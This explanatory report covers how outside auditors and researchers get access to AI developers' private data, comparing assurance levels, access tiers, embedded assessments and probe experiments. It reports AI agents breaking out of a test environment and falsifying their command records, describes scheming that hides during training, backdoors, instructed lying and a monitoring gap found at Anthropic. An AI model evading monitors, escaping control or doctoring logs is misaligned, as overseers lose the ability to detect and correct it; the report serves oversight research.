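# Researcher and Auditor Access to AI Developers' Private Data

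## What AI developers hold, who asks to see it, and how access is given

Companies that build large AI models publish information such as test scores, safety policies and reports on how people use their products, but they keep most of the underlying material private. This non-public material is called developer data, and an outsider who wants to check whether a model is as safe as its maker says usually needs some of it. In this field, an audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its approach partly on financial auditing, where the auditor reads confidential records and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on.

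Schemes for showing sensitive data to outsiders are older than the AI industry. Statistical offices and health services have run them for years, and much of the vocabulary for access to AI developers' data comes from these schemes. Some of them had good rules on paper but weak enforcement, and few people tested whether the rules worked. Audits of AI developers may have the same problems.

### What the companies hold

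Training data is the text, code, images and other material a model learned from. Outsiders with access to it can check whether the developer used copyrighted books or private records. They can also check whether it contains the questions from a published test, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights. As training proceeds, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. An evaluator can test a series of checkpoints to learn when a capability appeared, such as skill at breaking into computers, and how later safety training changed it.

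A published evaluation score is based on transcripts, which contain the prompts, the model's answers, and the rules for marking them. Someone who reads the transcripts can see whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the testing software broke. Without them, outsiders have to take the score on trust. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* complains that developers advertise safety based on internal red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate the results.

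Usage logs record what people typed and what the model replied, and they are the best evidence of how often a harm occurs among real users. Incident records cover failures, break-ins and misuse, and an investigator can use them to reconstruct what went wrong, when the company knew and what it did next. Internal documents such as board minutes, approval emails and escalation threads help show whether the company followed its own safety policy when it decided to release a model. Brundage and colleagues also list staff interviews, organisation charts and casual conversations with employees. They reported that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained its model.

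Using a model is different from seeing its developer's data. In July 2026, OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to academics, mainly in mathematics and the sciences. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) pointed out that people who study AI itself mainly ask for weights and training data, which the offer did not provide. OpenAI and Anthropic say that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse.

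Specialists grade access to the model by depth. With black-box access, an outsider sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to the words it might have written. White-box access extends to the weights and to the activations, the numbers the model computes while it works on an answer. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tie documents to the same scale in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI. Under their scheme, an evaluator with black-box access gets only basic documentation, while one with white-box access gets the training data too. Brundage and colleagues keep documents and logs apart from the scale, which seems better because the minutes of a board meeting can be decisive for someone who has no need to see the weights.

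### Who asks

Academic researchers want to choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they usually have no right to the data. As Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains, they can read analyses that the labs publish, which often address questions the labs chose, or study public collections of chats, which skew toward casual use. They also run a legal risk. According to Stanford HAI, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbor, which would give good-faith testers the kind of protection that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already have.

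Contracted evaluators test models or safeguards by agreement with the developer. METR and Apollo Research, both non-profits, are among the best known. Government bodies do similar work; the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Evaluators often see more than academics do, but a developer that dislikes the result can decline to invite them back.

An auditor's job overlaps with an evaluator's but differs from it. An evaluator might report that a model can write working malware, while an auditor would report whether the developer had the safeguards that its own policy or the law requires for such a model. One organisation can fill several roles. METR, for example, has tested models before release, reviewed companies' risk reports and, in 2026, studied usage data as a research partner of Anthropic.

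Regulators and litigants can seek a developer's data without its consent. A regulator can use whatever powers a statute gives it, and a litigant can ask a court to order the other side to hand over evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 over chatbots and mental health, and a letter a month later in which 42 US state attorneys general demanded safeguards from chatbot developers. Legal compulsion can produce material that no company would volunteer, though it often comes only after someone has been hurt.

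### How access is given

In the loosest arrangement, the researcher signs a data use agreement and downloads a copy of the data to work on using their own systems. The holder then relies on the researcher to follow the agreement. UK Biobank, which holds health data from half a million volunteers, shared data this way for years.

In a secure research environment, approved researchers log in to a controlled computer system, analyse the data there and take away only results that have passed an output check by staff. The University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* describes how this works in the university's environment for health data. Only summary data may leave, and staff review every result for the risk that someone could recognise a patient in it. The same check covers the outputs of AI models.

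An outsider can use a programming interface (an API) to send queries and receive answers without browsing the stored material. Most evaluators access models this way. A developer can offer the same kind of access to its logs by running an outsider's queries on them and returning totals.

On-site reading suits documents too sensitive to send outside the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team read such material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In a more extensive arrangement, called an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company for weeks or months.

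The last way to give access is through a hardware enclave, a sealed region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. In principle, an auditor's program can run inside it on the developer's data, and only the agreed result comes out.

This rough ranking is based on how little of the raw material the outsider can take away or browse freely. But an auditor may well learn more from a day of reading board minutes than from a month of queries.

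### The Five Safes

People who run data access schemes commonly plan them with a checklist called the Five Safes. It began at the UK's Office for National Statistics, according to Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), as a description of the office's own data laboratory. The framework's website, *The Five Safes*, puts it as five questions:

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible?
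- Safe people: can the users be trusted to handle the data properly?
- Safe data: could the data itself disclose something about someone?
- Safe settings: does the place of access limit unauthorised use and mistakes?
- Safe outputs: do the published results give anything away?

A scheme need not score well on all five. *Using the Five Safes*, a companion page, explains that only the combination matters. A statistical office that puts a file on the open web has no control over people, projects or settings, so it must fully anonymise the data. In a secure research environment, the other controls are strong, so the data can be highly detailed.

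The Five Safes framework is influential but vague. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique of the framework, notes that governments in Australia, New Zealand and the UK had adopted it as policy or written it into legislation. Bailie (2025), in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*, describes it as a division of disclosure risk into five dimensions with a loose set of guidelines attached. The framework gives data holders five questions but sets no standard for adequate answers, so two holders can both follow it and protect people to very different degrees.

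Moore and colleagues used chat logs from users to study how chatbots harm vulnerable people. They advertised for volunteers and worked with a support group, and collected transcripts from 19 people, with 391,562 messages in all. Because these people came forward after a chatbot hurt them, their transcripts cannot show how common the harm is. A researcher who wants to measure that has to ask a developer for data.

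A developer willing to help could follow the procedure Anthropic used in 2026 for three studies of conversations with its model Claude, by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. None of the studies was about delusions, but the same steps would work for one that was. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the steps.

For safe projects, researchers submitted a proposal listing their exact questions, which company lawyers and privacy staff reviewed. For safe people, Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, and signed an agreement with each. Other researchers could not join the pilot, but the company has since put up a form for those interested. For safe settings, the conversations stayed on Anthropic's own servers. A tool called Anthropic Insights had Claude read each conversation and answer the researcher's questions about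 it, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. The tool then tallied the answers or grouped similar conversations into clusters. For safe data, each study used a random sample of about 250,000 conversations from consumer accounts, and the tool dropped any cluster with too few conversations or users.

Safe outputs got the most attention. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before release. Anthropic then gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify somebody. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project, so Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size.

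This protects users' privacy but is probably too strict for a study of harm. The Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* that it could not examine how individual conversations unfold using grouped results. Yet the most telling results in Moore and colleagues are of this kind. Declarations of romantic interest tended to come before much longer exchanges, and when users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Researchers also cannot follow one person over several weeks using a random sample of single conversations. A secure research environment in which a few approved people could read the conversations would suit a study of harm better, but it would depend much more on safe people and safe outputs.

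### Protection in both directions

The five questions are mostly about the danger an outsider poses to the data. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, list seven security risks of giving evaluators access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from what the evaluator sees, tampering, bypass of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that outlasts the evaluation. Sharing chat logs also puts at risk the privacy of the people who wrote them.

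The outsider needs protection as well, and the Five Safes offer little. A developer can narrow the scope, for example by allowing tests of its public product but not of a stronger model it uses internally. It can choose which data the outsider sees. If the contract gives it a redaction right, it can also remove findings from the outsider's report before publication. The public seldom knows which of these has happened because, as Brundage and colleagues report, developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. They add that an evaluator that hopes for access to a developer's next model has a reason to soften its conclusions about the current one.

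Anthropic's agreements for the pilot dealt with part of this. The company could review the researchers' work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners were free to publish their findings, including inconvenient ones. But Anthropic made the final decision on which data to share, and the two sides describe what it withheld differently. Shao and colleagues write that the company removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they did not comply with its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters that described misuse, and cut or edited only those that described how users got around safeguards. For Stanford, these were 1.9% of the clusters Anthropic reviewed, covering 4.28% of conversations. The amounts are compatible, but the descriptions conflict. Anyone studying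 harm would need to know which is right, because if Stanford's is, the conversations that broke the policies are missing from the data.

### How protections fail

A compliance gap is the difference between what the parties to an access or audit agreement promise and what they do. For example, there is a compliance gap if a developer agrees to give an evaluator every transcript from its tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens but hands over only the last month's.

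Enforcement weakness means that breaches are unlikely to be detected, or carry little penalty when they are. For example, suppose a university team promises not to copy chat logs onto personal laptops, but the developer never inspects the laptops and the contract only lets it ask the team to delete any copies. Enforcement is weak in this case even if the team keeps its promise.

Evaluation weakness means that nobody has tested whether a protection or an audit achieves its purpose. Suppose an auditor reads the manual and interviews the staff each year, then certifies that a developer's monitoring system catches misuse. Everyone follows the contract, and a regulator is ready to fine anyone who doesn't. But nobody has tested the system on known cases of misuse to see how many it catches.

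The Imperial College exercise was a test of this sort for privacy, but the research side of the same pilot was checked less thoroughly. The Stanford group tried each of its questions on ten public conversations and found that Claude's labels matched its own 56% of the time. It then reworded the questions until the labels for those ten matched perfectly, which is weak evidence that Claude labelled the other quarter of a million conversations accurately. Anthropic had earlier measured the tool's accuracy at sorting conversations by topic, but not at answering questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, which are the questions researchers studying harm would ask.

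## Theories of how much access an audit needs

How much an auditor needs to see depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. A few weeks of API tests may be enough to show that a model can write working malware, but they cannot show that the company's staff are not using a second, less safe model. Some theories of access start from the company as a whole, and others from a single model.

### Four levels of assurance

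Brundage and colleagues start from the company and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. Each level adds to the access given at the level before it. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an API; some interviews; written statements by the company | Three weeks of tests gave no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
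| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and past incidents; interviews across departments | The auditor re-ran the company's capability tests with the same results, and staff followed the release procedure | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | No training run above an agreed size has gone undisclosed | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply |
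| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At the two lower levels of assurance, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but probably not a company that deliberately deceives them. Limited assurance relies so heavily on what the company tells auditors that it would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Brundage and colleagues still recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

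Much of the extra access is meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor checks one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The auditor may test the flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter after the test. Components that are safe individually may be unsafe when combined. Strong defenses on a public product are also little evidence that the servers holding the weights are secure.

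In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that high and very high assurance were not yet feasible, for three reasons. The first is that an auditor at these levels has to know that nothing important is missing, yet someone can switch off a safety feature or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick and leave little trace. One remedy is compute accounting, a tally of what the company's chips were used for. A secret training run would show up as a gap, but the tally is hard to compile reliably.

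The evidence an auditor wants is also often mixed with trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, but they need too much computation to be practical at scale. Finally, a developer can change its systems at any time, so an auditor has to detect changes and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold, but there is no consensus on which changes should count. Brundage and colleagues guessed that high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

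### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that no model has acted against it during internal use. Developers now use models as agents that write code and run experiments, so "acting against" the developer could mean sabotaging work, evading monitoring or taking computing power without permission.

With limited assurance, the auditor could test the model for three weeks in staged situations where sabotage would be advantageous, and report that it behaved well. This is evidence of how the model tends to behave, but it doesn't show what happened inside the company last year, so the auditor would have to repeat the company's own statement about that.

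With moderate assurance, the auditor could read incident records, interview the people who run the monitoring and sample the logs. Suppose the company has logs of a million agent sessions, and the auditor reads 1,000 chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. By a standard statistical rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 sessions in 1,000 are bad, but there could still be nearly 3,000 bad sessions in the million. This calculation assumes that the logs are complete and that the auditor would recognise sabotage on reading it.

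An auditor with high assurance could run automated checks over all the logs, follow internal discussions of suspicious cases, and say that serious misbehaviour since the engagement began is unlikely. The remaining weakness at this level is that the monitoring could be corrupted. This matters more for this claim than for most because the model under suspicion may be able to doctor the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and some of them falsified the records of their own commands as they did so.

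Very high assurance would make such falsification much harder. Tamper-evident logs would reveal alterations. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, would help show that no machine was running something else. But the logs would not cover the years before the company installed them, and someone would still have to judge whether an agent that deleted a file was sabotaging a project or doing routine cleanup.

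So no level of access supports the claim as the developer worded it. At most, an auditor could sign a narrower statement that they found no actions of specified kinds on a given list of systems since a given date. Disproving the claim is much easier, since one clear case is enough.

### Three levels of access to a model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) starts with the case of outside evaluators testing a single model before release. It distinguishes how deeply they can probe the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

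At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators query the model, read its written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off, and test versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer tells them which sensitive topics were in the training data and how well its filters perform. AL2 adds the model's word probabilities, fuller descriptions of the developer's own tests, and fine-tuning, or further training on the evaluator's data. AL3 adds full access to the model's activations and gradients (the values used to adjust the model during training), a detailed breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

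These levels are an attempt to define the "appropriate" access that developers agree to give outside evaluators when they sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models and AL2 for big jumps in capability, and they think developers could already provide AL2.

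The match is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that the Code allows others. Even AL1 involved more than some evaluators were getting. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, for example, had about a week. Defining "best practice" by what developers accept among themselves is also a problem, because developers who all offer little access can keep the standard low.

The two scales are easy to confuse. An evaluator with AL3 access might know one model thoroughly but not know how staff use it, which would fall short of moderate assurance about the company. The scales also define "black-box" differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind the word probabilities, in black-box access for limited assurance, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues class logits as grey-box. If a report mentions only "black-box testing", readers therefore can't tell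 whether the evaluators had access to logits.

### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues made this argument in 2024, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and later frameworks build on it. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues present it, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An auditor who is looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know the most a model can do when someone tries hard.
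2. An auditor who sees only outputs has to find this out by trying prompts, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.
3. The result therefore depends on which prompts the auditor thinks of. Some faults, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), may never appear.
4. Methods that use the model's internals, or retrain it, can find behaviour that prompting misses.
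5. So a clean result from black-box tests is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The second and third premises are hard to dispute. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With access to the model's word probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

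The fourth premise has good support. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and reveal an ability it already had, and evaluators can alter a model's activations directly to see how it behaves. But the evidence for full white-box methods comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

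The argument is also narrower than its slogan because it applies only to audits that find no danger. If black-box testers get a model to produce working attack code, they have shown the danger and don't need its weights. The argument also doesn't show that white-box access is enough, since an auditor can't learn from the weights whether the company's monitoring was switched on.

### What developers object to, and the replies

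Developers worry first about trade secrets. Even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design, such as the size of its internal layers. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. One response is structured access, in which evaluators use some of the deeper tools through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Another is to restrict the evaluators themselves, for example with a cooling-off period during which they may not take a job with a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute GovAI, points out that a company's own employees may be able to leave for a competitor at once. An evaluator bound by a cooling-off period could therefore be less of a risk than an employee.

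Theft of the weights would be worse, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. White-box access makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, and stolen login credentials are a common way into any organisation. In response, Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate each kind of access against each type of security risk, then assign safeguards to the developer, the evaluator or both. Their principles include giving evaluators only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and having everyone plan as if a breach will happen. They also distinguish reading a model's internals from changing them, which is useful because many audits only need to read them.

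This is a sensible way to plan, but it doesn't settle how much access is enough, which Hurel and colleagues say they are not trying to define. Their severity ratings are indicative and come from expert workshops and consultations. A developer could still cite a high rating to justify refusing access, so the ratings would be more useful alongside an equally explicit estimate of what an auditor would miss without that access.

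Privacy is a more limited objection. It applies to users' conversations and to staff message channels, which mix safety matters with personal ones. Developers can remove personal details, use software to summarise the material, or check the auditor's notes before they leave the building, as staff do in secure research environments. Each of these measures gives the developer some influence over what the auditor learns, so the auditor needs a way to check them, such as comparing a random sample of summaries with the originals.

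The last complaint is delay. Twenty business days is a long time in a release schedule, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test the wrong version. Using standard contracts and assigning a staff member to help the evaluators would save some time. Evaluators can also work during training. Weak oversight also causes delays. After the July incident, OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed model development".

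The one objection these replies do not remove is that an auditor may find something embarrassing and a court may demand the auditor's records, as one did when it ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk but concede that developers will largely have to accept it, because an audit that could not reveal problems would be worthless.

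### Working inside the company

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose embedded assessments that give outsiders roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment staff. Brundage and colleagues had already mentioned embedded auditors as a low-tech way to do continuous monitoring.

The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that it partly removes the trade-off between access and security. Evaluators who read sensitive material on company laptops in a company office can see more than remote ones, and the developer does not have to send anything over the internet. They can also follow up surprises, help fix weaknesses before an accident, and start work quickly after one. The evidence that this works at AI companies is limited but encouraging. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, an evaluator from METR found that changing a single setting made an agent's activity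 look like a kind that the monitoring did not cover. White-box access to Claude would not have revealed this gap, which METR said would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who did not know Anthropic's systems.

The paper sets out seven questions that the two sides should settle beforehand, and recommends an answer to each:

- What do the evaluators examine? At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models have picked up harmful aims.
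- How do they gather information? From systems, staff and documents together, so that they can check one against another. A developer that refuses a request should give its reasons.
- How long do they stay? Continuously, because a finding about a fast-changing system soon goes out of date.
- When do assessments happen, if continuous presence is not yet possible? At regular intervals, with extra reviews after incidents or major changes. Unannounced visits are another option.
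- What are the terms? A contract should cover access, security, independence and legal protection for good-faith work.
- What does the public learn? Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and say whether any redactions affect their conclusions. The developer may remove sensitive information but not findings it merely dislikes.
- Who hears about serious problems? A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body. Escalation to government should come later, as the practice matures.

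Under this approach, evaluators checking the claim about internal use would test whether the company would notice if a model misbehaved, which is probably a better question than whether any model ever did. They could plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many the monitors catch.

The proposal is weaker on enforcement. In the recommended starting version, if a company ignores a finding, the last resort is that company's own board. The paper also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication. It notes that the public would then not see adverse findings, and calls for guarantees against such blocking. Without those guarantees, the developers with the least to hide would be the most willing to publish.

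Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine how the developer trained the model. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another aim. Scheming may grow during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing such thoughts down or learns to phrase them innocently. Tests of the finished model would then miss it. Apollo proposes training-run assessments, in which a third party would examine intermediate checkpoints, training tasks, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. If outsiders do not carry out the whole assessment, they could verify the developer's own safety claims.

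Starting from a claim helps both sides identify which records matter. If a developer says that signs of scheming did not increase during training, an evaluator needs checkpoints from the whole run and has little use for board minutes. But the developer picks the claims and can keep quiet about the rest. As an easy first step, evaluators could write tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints, though they would have to trust the developer to run them properly. Although Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, and so has an interest in the demand for them, its reasoning about hidden scheming is plausible.

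### Whether closeness costs independence

The main argument against embedding is that evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may come to see things as the staff do. They make friends there, may hope for a job at the company, and depend on its goodwill for their next placement.

Some of this applies to any evaluator. A remote tester also wants access to the next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that problems tend to follow when companies choose their own auditors. In other fields, a common rule of thumb treats a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. Because there are so few frontier developers, an AI auditor may struggle to stay under that limit, whether its staff work on site or remotely.

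Embedding evaluators at a developer worsens the problem of familiarity. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring a cooling-off period before they join a developer they assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Apollo Research already bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Rotation removes experienced evaluators, and the METR finding depended on knowledge that a newcomer would need weeks to acquire. Outside review seems the better remedy while evaluators are scarce, because it keeps the experienced evaluator in place and adds a reviewer with no personal ties to the developer's staff.

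Security measures can also weaken an audit. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would allow a developer to monitor what evaluators do and to screen material before it leaves. But a developer that owns the evaluator's laptop and reads its activity log can see which questions worry the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company cannot observe or influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare for the next round. The two positions could be compatible if a separate security team kept the logs and the people under assessment could not read them, but the contract would have to require this.

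The precedents for embedding evaluators also offer only limited support for voluntary arrangements, because they involve government inspectors whom the inspected company cannot send home. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks. A voluntary evaluator is there by invitation, so these precedents do not show that one could work on site for years without the backing of a public authority. Much of the objection is therefore about who appoints, pays and can dismiss the evaluators. At high assurance, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to provide the money.

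## Experiments on auditor access and auditor independence

An audit can be limited by how much of a model the auditor sees, and also by other things, such as how many queries the auditor may send or how much computing power is available to analyse the answers. Most arguments about access assume that seeing more of the model leads to a better audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much each of these factors matters by simulating audits whose right answers were already known.

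### Trading access for data

In these experiments the auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes in information about a model and outputs a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. Goyal and colleagues trained each probe on labelled examples and scored it on new ones. They increased its access in steps, starting with only the model's answer. The next step added a measure of the model's confidence, and later steps added activations from the hidden layers, which lie between the model's input and output, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which represented computing power.

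They then drew level curves, which connect the combinations of resources that produce equally good audits. The table gives some of their scores for detecting lies by Mistral 24B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

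| Transcripts | Reply text only | Plus word probabilities | Plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 180 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An auditor with word probabilities but no hidden layers needs 3,000 transcripts to score 0.88. With access to one hidden layer, the auditor needs only 180 to reach the same score, about one-seventeenth as many. A developer that refuses to reveal activations could therefore offer more transcripts instead, and the auditor would know roughly how many to ask for.

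More transcripts do not always make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. On Qwen 72B, a larger open model, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored only 0.88. Averaged over the four language models in the experiment, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers did slightly worse than 100 with one.

### Estimating a fairness gap

If a lender's model approves 60% of men and 45% of women, its fairness gap is the difference, 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. They used probes to estimate each gap with between 4 and 100 queries.

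Deeper access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points as long as the probe was not too small. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, which the auditor already has but in too small a number. If an auditor directly compares 50 yes-or-no answers from each group, chance alone gives a typical error of up to about 10 points. With 5,000 answers from each group, the error is about 1 point.

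### Passing an audit by answering selectively

That calculation assumes that the lender answers honestly. Suppose the auditor submits applications for ten men and ten women to the lender's model, which approves six of the men and four of the women. The lender recognises the auditor's account and, for two of the rejected women, sends back the approval the model gave a similar applicant. The auditor counts six approvals in each group and reports no gap.

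Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch this kind of substitution, using 1,500 more small classifiers. Half of the responses were honest. The other half, along with any accompanying confidence scores and activations, came from a different input. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the confidence score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries helped little, and larger probes rarely helped.

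Access to the hidden layers is the best defence against selective answering. The layer nearest the input is particularly useful when the auditor has enough queries, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. In the lending example, an auditor who submitted an income of $30,000 might find that the activations fit an income of $45,000. The defence is still far from complete, as the average gains add up to a score of only about 0.69. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which performed close to chance, so a well-resourced auditor would do better.

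Detection also depends heavily on how carefully the developer cheats. The researchers made detection hard by choosing substitutes that resembled the original input and on which the model was about equally confident. In a simpler version, they chose the most similar input with the opposite answer. Nearly all of these substitutes were borderline cases with confidence scores close to zero, and the scores alone were enough to detect the cheating almost every time.

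A determined developer could also fabricate the activations. Goyal and colleagues point out that this is harder than changing an answer, since the activations in many layers have to be consistent with one another, but an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to notice. An auditor who could run the weights independently would not need the developer's answers, but would have to confirm that the developer uses the same weights to serve customers. Auditors could also take simpler precautions that the experiment did not cover, such as sending queries through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer cannot tell which answers to alter, or comparing the test answers with logs of what real applicants received.

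### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used replies from four open language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the main set of examples, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The model also receives an instruction, hidden from the user, either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

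One hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The researchers then tested the same probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice test about weapons. In a third, it lies about its own character. With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kinds of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

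More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for Meta's Llama 70B scored 0.57 with word probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the hidden layers. Scores for Mistral fell from 0.56 to 0.47. On the false denials, though, probes for Qwen scored 0.87 with full access, compared with 0.63 with the reply text alone. When probes had access to hidden layers, training on more examples also lowered the average score on new lies, though not for every model and type of lie.

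This is probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues included the instruction to deceive when they computed the activations, and they acknowledge that their probes may partly have picked it up. If so, some of the gain from the first hidden layer comes from detecting an instruction to lie, which an auditor would not find in a model that deceives on its own initiative. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for white-box access than a reader would infer from the headline figure.

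### What a simulated audit leaves out

The researchers could train their probes only because they knew which replies were lies. An auditor examining a new model rarely has thousands of confirmed lies to train on, and the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that using examples from elsewhere is risky. The classifiers in the other two tasks had just five input features and ran on invented data, so we can learn little about a commercial system from the exact exchange rates.

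The experiments also leave out much of what auditors do. The probes could not choose a new question after a suspicious answer, retrain the model, read its training data or interview anybody. The largest probe had only about 200,000 parameters, so the finding that computing power matters little for detecting lies does not show that an auditor can do without the budget to run AI agents against a model for weeks. Each score is also only a lower limit on what the probe's resources allow, because a better method might achieve more with them.

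Goyal and colleagues offer their method as a template for other tasks, and it seems best used that way. The differences between the three tasks also support matching the level of access to the conclusion an auditor wants to sign, as Brundage and colleagues do with their assurance levels. If every contract set the same level, some audits would have more access than they need and others would have too little.

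### Games with a hidden fault

Auditing games come closer to a real audit. One group trains a fault into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is, using whatever methods its access allows.

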